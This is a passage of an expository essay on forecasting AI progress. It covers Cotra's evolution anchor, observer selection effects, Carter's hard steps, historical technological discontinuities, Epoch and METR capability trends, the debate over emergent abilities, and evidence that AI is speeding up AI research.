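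Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning may depend on the older parts of the brain and not be a separate skill. He suggests that AI reasons best where it can get quick and accurate feedback. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, which weakens his view that superhuman reasoning is a myth but fits his point about feedback, because a computer can check a proof.

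Figure's test is further evidence that data and feedback matter more than a skill's age. Its system completed 56 percent of the trials when trained with the company's recordings of human behavior and 9 percent without them. Folding a towel draws on equally old skills in both cases. Age may explain why people need so little instruction to fold towels and robots need so much, as a defender of Moravec could argue, but it gives no reason to expect the difficulty to last once companies have collected enough recordings.

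### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it takes to produce a mind, whereas Moravec had asked how much computing power it takes to run one. Her 2020 draft report forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning comparable in its effects to the Industrial Revolution. She used six "biological anchors", each giving a different estimate of the computation needed to train such an AI.

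The largest, the evolution anchor, is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have done since they first evolved. It has three factors:

- **Animals alive at one time:** about 10²¹, most of them tiny, like the nematode worms that are abundant today.
- **Computation per animal:** about 10⁴ operations per second, for a worm with around 300 neurons.
- **Time:** somewhat less than a billion years, or on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds.

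Multiplied together, they give

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Animals with large brains are so rare that they add little to the total number of neurons. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that the world's insects have up to 10²⁴ neurons between them, while all the humans alive before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation eight years before Cotra. They imagined a computer that simulates 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution and finishes in one year. Depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, the computer would have to do between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Over a year, that comes to between about 10³⁸ and 10⁵¹ operations. Cotra's figure lies within this range, but the top is ten trillion times the bottom.

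The lifetime anchor is much smaller. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person reaches 32 after about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so the total by that age is about 10²⁴ operations. This leaves out everything that evolution built into the brain before birth. The evolution anchor includes that as well as the brain activity of every worm and insect that had nothing to do with human origins.

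Developers had reached 10²⁴ operations by the end of 2021 without producing transformative AI, so the lifetime anchor was too low for the methods of that time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest training runs kept growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year, as Epoch found they had since 2010, they would have reached roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. That is thousands of times the lifetime anchor, but the evolution anchor is about 25 trillion times larger than that figure.

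Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast. It makes more sense as a rough upper bound on the computation needed. Human intelligence evolved without being a goal, so engineers who aim for it should need less. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, much of natural selection was for other traits, such as those involved in the constant contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Selection often worked against intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature.

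Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all we know, avoiding this waste could reduce the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If training runs kept growing 4.5 times a year, they would reach the full requirement of 10⁴¹ operations in about 2047. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would bring that date forward to around 2040, and a reduction of 10 to about 2032. With a reduction of 25, developers would have passed the requirement decades ago. This growth rate is unlikely to last, because the largest runs would soon cost more than any company could pay.

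The upper bound is not strict either. Animals lived in the real world, which evolution did not have to simulate. An artificial search that had to simulate bodies and surroundings in detail, as well as brains, could take far more than 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom think this is unlikely, because an environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains, evolution and AI training use computation in such different ways that the amount one of them needed is almost no guide to what the others need. The amount AI needs also falls as researchers discover better methods. Cotra's model included such improvements, but it needed a rate of improvement, which cannot come from biology. If better methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, for example, it falls about a thousandfold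 in 25 years.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, for reasons that had little to do with the evolution anchor. One was that AI might transform the world by speeding up research, even if it couldn't replace people in most kinds of work.

### Reasoning from our own existence

Even a rough upper bound holds only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence. The fact that human intelligence evolved does not by itself show this, because everyone who asks how much luck was needed lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

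Imagine two universes, each with a million planets that have simple animals. In the first, intelligence evolves easily, and 100,000 of the planets produce a civilization. In the second, it is hard to evolve, and only one planet does. Suppose we initially think we are equally likely to live in either.

If astronomers had picked one of the planets at random and then found a civilization on it, the discovery would favor the easy universe by 100,000 to one. We are on Earth because it produced us, not because anyone picked it in advance, so the simple argument from evolution mistakenly treats it as a randomly picked planet.

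Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, each person should reason as if picked at random from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. In both universes, every intelligent being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so this discovery leaves the odds even.

Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor, other things being equal, hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. If the civilizations are of similar size, the easy universe has 100,000 times as many observers, so the odds become 100,000 to one in its favor. The simple argument gave the same answer for a different reason.

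The self-indication assumption saves the evolutionary argument, but it can outweigh almost any evidence. In the hard case of Shulman and Bostrom's example, intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets. Even if biologists found evidence that favored the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone using this assumption would remain practically certain that the hard case was false. The assumption also implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist should become certain that they do. Many people find it hard to accept that their mere existence justifies such strong conclusions about the world.

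Those who prefer the self-sampling assumption need evidence that observers would not inevitably find. All observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry, but they could exist on a planet without clever crows and octopuses. Convergent evolution therefore provides some of this evidence, but only for steps that separate lineages took independently.

The choice of rule also affects the evolution anchor. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, a search that repeated evolution from the first nervous systems would typically need a million attempts, which would raise the requirement from 10⁴¹ to about 10⁴⁷ operations.

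### Hard steps and the time they take

The date when evolution reached a step doesn't always show how difficult the step was, although Moravec assumed it did. The physicist Brandon Carter showed why in 1983. If a step would usually take evolution far longer than a planet stays habitable, it will happen in time on only a few planets. On those planets, it is about equally likely to happen in any habitable year, so on average it happens halfway through the habitable period. This is true whether the step would typically take 100 billion years or 100 trillion.

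With more such steps, the average times divide the period evenly. If a planet is habitable for a time *T* and has to complete *n* hard steps in order, the average gap between steps on the successful planets is

*T* / (*n* + 1).

If all *n* hard steps happen while a planet is habitable, the average time left after the last step is the same as the average time between steps, which is the habitable period divided by *n* + 1. Earth may stay habitable for complex life for roughly another billion years, out of a total of about five billion. If humans appeared at a typical time, *n* + 1 is about 5, which suggests about four hard steps. Candidates include the origin of life, cells with a nucleus and human intelligence.

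Carter noted that humans took more than four billion years to appear, which is close to the whole time that Earth can support them. This looked like a coincidence, because nothing in biology seems to connect the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's habitable period. If it usually takes far longer than that period, the few cases where it evolves in time would tend to come late, as ours did. Carter concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

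If he was right, Moravec could not use evolutionary time to measure difficulty, at least for the hard steps. One step could be a thousand times less likely than another and still take no longer on the planets that completed both. But a step that was unlikely in evolution may not be hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom note that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. An unlikely step would have little bearing on AI if it produced the first cells or the first cells with a nucleus, but it could matter a great deal if it produced the design of neurons or the last changes to the human brain.

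In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and three colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. Their reassessment in Science Advances gives several reasons besides difficulty why a step might seem to have happened only once. Other organisms may also have taken the step but died out and left no recognizable fossils. The first organisms to take it may have filled the niche and kept others from following, much as the first technological species may prevent a second.

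Mills and colleagues also argue that biology and the lifetime of the planet are connected. Large, active animals need plenty of oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air contained too little. Animals may have evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and humans in turn after them. On this account, humans arrived neither early nor late, and animals took billions of years to appear mostly because the atmosphere changed slowly.

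The reassessment removes Carter's main reason for believing that intelligence is extremely unlikely, but it does not show that intelligence is likely. Oxygen may have been necessary for brains without making them probable. Biologists could test parts of the account by looking for extinct lineages that independently took one of the supposed hard steps, and astronomers by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets.

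## Measured progress in technology and AI, gradual or sudden

Researchers know of only one planet with life, but they have records of many technologies, so they can count how often progress in a technology has jumped and check whether progress in AI has done the same.

### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a study of 37 technological trends by AI Impacts, which also applied a version of Christiano's takeoff test to the past. The researchers measured each discontinuity by calculating how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracting the years it actually took. In an example from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year rises by 200 units in 5 years. That increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity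 is 95 years.

Ten events each produced a clear jump of more than a century. Five of them were:

| Event | What improved | Before | After | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Time for a short message to cross the Atlantic | Over a week | Less than a day | 2,085 |
| Nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | Speed of the fastest ships | About four times as fast | 351 |
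| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power compared with the same weight of TNT | About 2 | About 4,500 | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | About 30 degrees above absolute zero | Over 90 degrees | 140 |

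Steady progress in airplanes caused a sudden jump in the speed of transatlantic travel. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, not much faster than an ocean liner, and could cover only a few hundred feet. Planes then gained speed and range year by year. When they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean, the transatlantic speed record jumped because it reflected all the speed they had gained since 1903. Grace thinks that someone who watched rockets improve could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. Nuclear weapons were different because they released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used.

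A new mechanism can also change the rate of progress without causing a large jump. Jet engines increased the rate at which the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 mph per year, yet AI Impacts found no jump in the record equal to more than 25 years of progress at the previous rate.

Two of the trends came from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also showed no such jump when AlexNet, the network that brought many researchers back to neural networks, won a competition in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

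### How the assumed trend changes the size of a jump

Suppose a quantity rises from 100 to 200 in one step. That jump equals ten years' progress if the quantity had been growing by 10 units a year, but only about seven if it had been growing by 10 percent a year, because percentage growth compounds.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow another. The choice of trend greatly changes the result for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Growth did not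 continue along the curve, and shipbuilders apparently took forty years to build a larger ship.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts found that 32 percent of the trends it studied had at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. This figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers had asked people to suggest cases that looked abrupt. They describe it as a loose upper limit.

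The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not chosen them for their discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That makes 4 out of 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to about 10 percent. For technologies that have such a discontinuity, he put the chance of it happening in any one year at about 1 percent. For AI he raised these two figures to 30 percent and 2 percent, based on his forecasting experience rather than a calculation.

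Sempere's estimate depends on one person's quick judgments, but his sample is fairer. Large jumps therefore seem uncommon but not extremely rare, and a forecaster who expects one in AI needs some evidence specific to AI.

### A faster trend from 2024

Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary and is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI compared a straight line through the record scores with a line that bends once. The best-fitting bend was in April 2024, when progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

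A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more adjustable numbers. Epoch therefore compared the two using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes a model for each adjustable number. This criterion favored the bent line by 13.5 to 1, and a second one with a heavier penalty favored it by 5.7 to 1. Epoch also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random samples drawn from the data. The bent line scored better in about 90 percent of them on the first criterion and 80 percent on the second. There were only 17 record scores, however, so the speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

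Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, and repeated this with more data. The paper describes its ranking of the curves as approximate, not a formal statistical test. On three measures, progress had clearly sped up. The best description was a pair of lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data do not show whether the change was abrupt.

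The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. It gives a model five attempts to write a working program without outside tools. Companies had not trained their models for such conditions, which may explain the result. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily reward correct ones during training.

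Any jump in 2024 was small by AI Impacts' method, and the lasting change was in the rate of progress. Between May and December, the first reasoning models raised the record on Epoch's index from 132.3 to 142.3. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 14 months instead of 7, so the discontinuity was about seven months of progress.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time the professionals took. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

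Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything a professional does in two hours, because the measured tasks have clear goals, and the people timed on them were new to the projects and worked more slowly than someone familiar with the projects would.

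The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because its older ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

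The doubling time for AI's task horizon had shortened in stages. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about seven months historically, six months in 2024 and four and a half months in 2025. He had thought much larger training runs might bring a leap to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but no very large jump came. A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, and one of 3.6 months by about 10.

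AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress, which is hardly a usable threshold for something that doubles every seven months. At that rate, ten years of progress is a 145,000-fold increase. An AI would have to jump from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take about 70 years of full-time work. A jump of one year's progress would already be important, but AI Impacts' list would leave it out.

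*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. They could easily multiply that share only while it was small. The reasoning is sound as a conditional forecast of the kind Popper accepted, but the slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

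One new model is weak evidence about the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the model before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too low. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which was close to Cotra's guess, although METR had measured it on different tasks.

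The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

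Work inside AI companies may follow a different trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used index scores to estimate the task lengths METR's method would give for recent models, and compared them with data on real research tasks from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times and task lengths doubled every 3.6 months, real work would progress at the same rate as the tests, about a year and a half behind. But Naam reports that the gap has been growing, which would mean that METR's trend overstates how fast AI is improving at real work as well as how much it can do now.

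METR's tests of judgment had similar results. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Epoch's and METR's faster trends therefore apply mainly to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

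### Whether a bend comes from the scale

Gradual progress can look sudden because of how it is measured. AI researchers had an early dispute about this over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it had about 13 billion adjustable weights, and then its score rose sharply.

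Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right to receive any credit. If it gets each digit right 50 percent of the time, it will succeed on about 0.1 percent of attempts. At 80 percent per digit it will succeed about 11 percent of the time, at 90 percent about 35 percent, and at 99 percent about 90 percent. Steady improvement on each digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly right answers, its improvement looked smooth. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities they found in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

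Later work showed that scoring did not fully explain the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used graded scores. A jump in fully correct answers can also matter when a graded score rises smoothly, since an accountant, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit.

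In August 2026, Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extended the objection to measures of AI progress as a whole. Saying that progress has sped up requires a scale with equal steps, such as degrees Celsius. Test scores show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Epoch's index has equal steps only because its formula assumes them. It counts an improvement from 27 to 50 percent on a typical test as one unit and from 50 to 88 percent as two, and a different formula would give different steps.

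METR's scale has a real unit, the hour, but Lewis doubts that an AI with twice the time horizon is twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would have been a larger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

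He also suggests that the 2024 bend could have appeared without AI speeding up. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while the longer ones combine many steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred steps in a row about 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent, it will complete them about 61 percent of the time. As in the ten-digit problem, a small gain that hardly shows on the short tasks makes a large difference on the long ones, so measured progress should speed up when models reach the long tasks. Epoch's index may have a similar bend because researchers introduced many new reasoning tests in 2024, and these separate good models from slightly worse ones more sharply than older tests did. WeirdML V2, a single test that separates models less sharply, showed no bend.

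Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since AI may really have sped up at the same time as the tests changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to think it did. In data on 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Models could therefore pass from 2 to 30 minutes with little improvement. In the data that Epoch AI used, they had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 39 minutes. Each later doubling should have required a larger gain in ability than earlier ones, yet the doublings came faster. But Fithian's measure of difficulty also comes from a statistical model, so Lewis could raise the same objection to it.

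Lewis thinks that money is the least bad measure, because it at least tracks something people care about. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. These figures don't settle whether anything sped up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. If a large company grows 3.5 times a year and a company a tenth of its size grows 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.4 in the third, although neither company has changed its pace.

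### AI that does AI research

Studying how AI companies do their research is a more direct way to look for a new mechanism. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

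The main public evidence for acceleration is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic was making nearly two years' progress per year, measured at the earlier pace. Different ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The measurement-scale objection applies here too, because the 1.9 comes from the same kind of index.

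Outsiders cannot check most of METR's other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers advance faster.

Anthropic's new unreleased models help to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. When METR added the unreleased models, a single step no longer fit the data, because scores had kept rising at the faster rate.

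Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If METR is right, AI now contributes much more to its own progress than it did when AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether the feedback will strengthen by dividing it into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the findings are strong evidence for the first stage but weaker evidence for the second, because researchers also need computers to run experiments.

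The speedup so far limits how severe that bottleneck can be. If waiting for experiments took up half of research time before AI, and AI couldn't shorten the wait, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace of research. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it has already made research about 1.7 times as fast, so waiting can't have taken up more than about 58 percent of the time. A share of 40 percent would still cap the speedup at 2.5 times. Davidson accepts that computing power may yet become the limit, and considers an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability, more likely than before but far from inevitable.

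### Steady gains with abrupt effects

Mathematicians saw a sudden change in 2026, whether or not AI's underlying ability jumped. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in early December, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most prominent problems in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 through 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

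Steady progress could produce such a burst if many of the problems are about equally hard. Suppose that 32 of them lie within a fourfold range of difficulty, measured by the time an expert would need, and that AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. AI would solve none of the 32 for years, then all of them within about seven months. The count of solved problems also leaves out partial progress, because a partly solved problem adds nothing to it, just as a partly correct ten-digit answer scores nothing.

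The count can't show how much of the burst came from greater ability, because companies may also have tried more problems than before. But djbinder found no evidence that AI had mainly resolved conjectures that a single counterexample could disprove. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Other fields may change more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for instance, still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

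Progress in mathematics is consistent with their view, because an AI's result faces few obstacles to having an effect there. A computer can check a proof in a formal language, and no regulator has to approve a theorem. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which agrees with METR's results on judgment. A sudden change in a field where institutions do present obstacles would count against their argument. By late 2026, the world economy had not come close to the doubling in Christiano's test.

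Kapoor and colleagues' view is less reassuring about AI research itself. An AI company can use a better model for its own research the day the model finishes training, without waiting for customers, courts or regulators. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. If institutions slow the use of AI everywhere except inside the companies that build it, AI could become much more capable before the effects are widely visible, just as planes became faster for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic nonstop.
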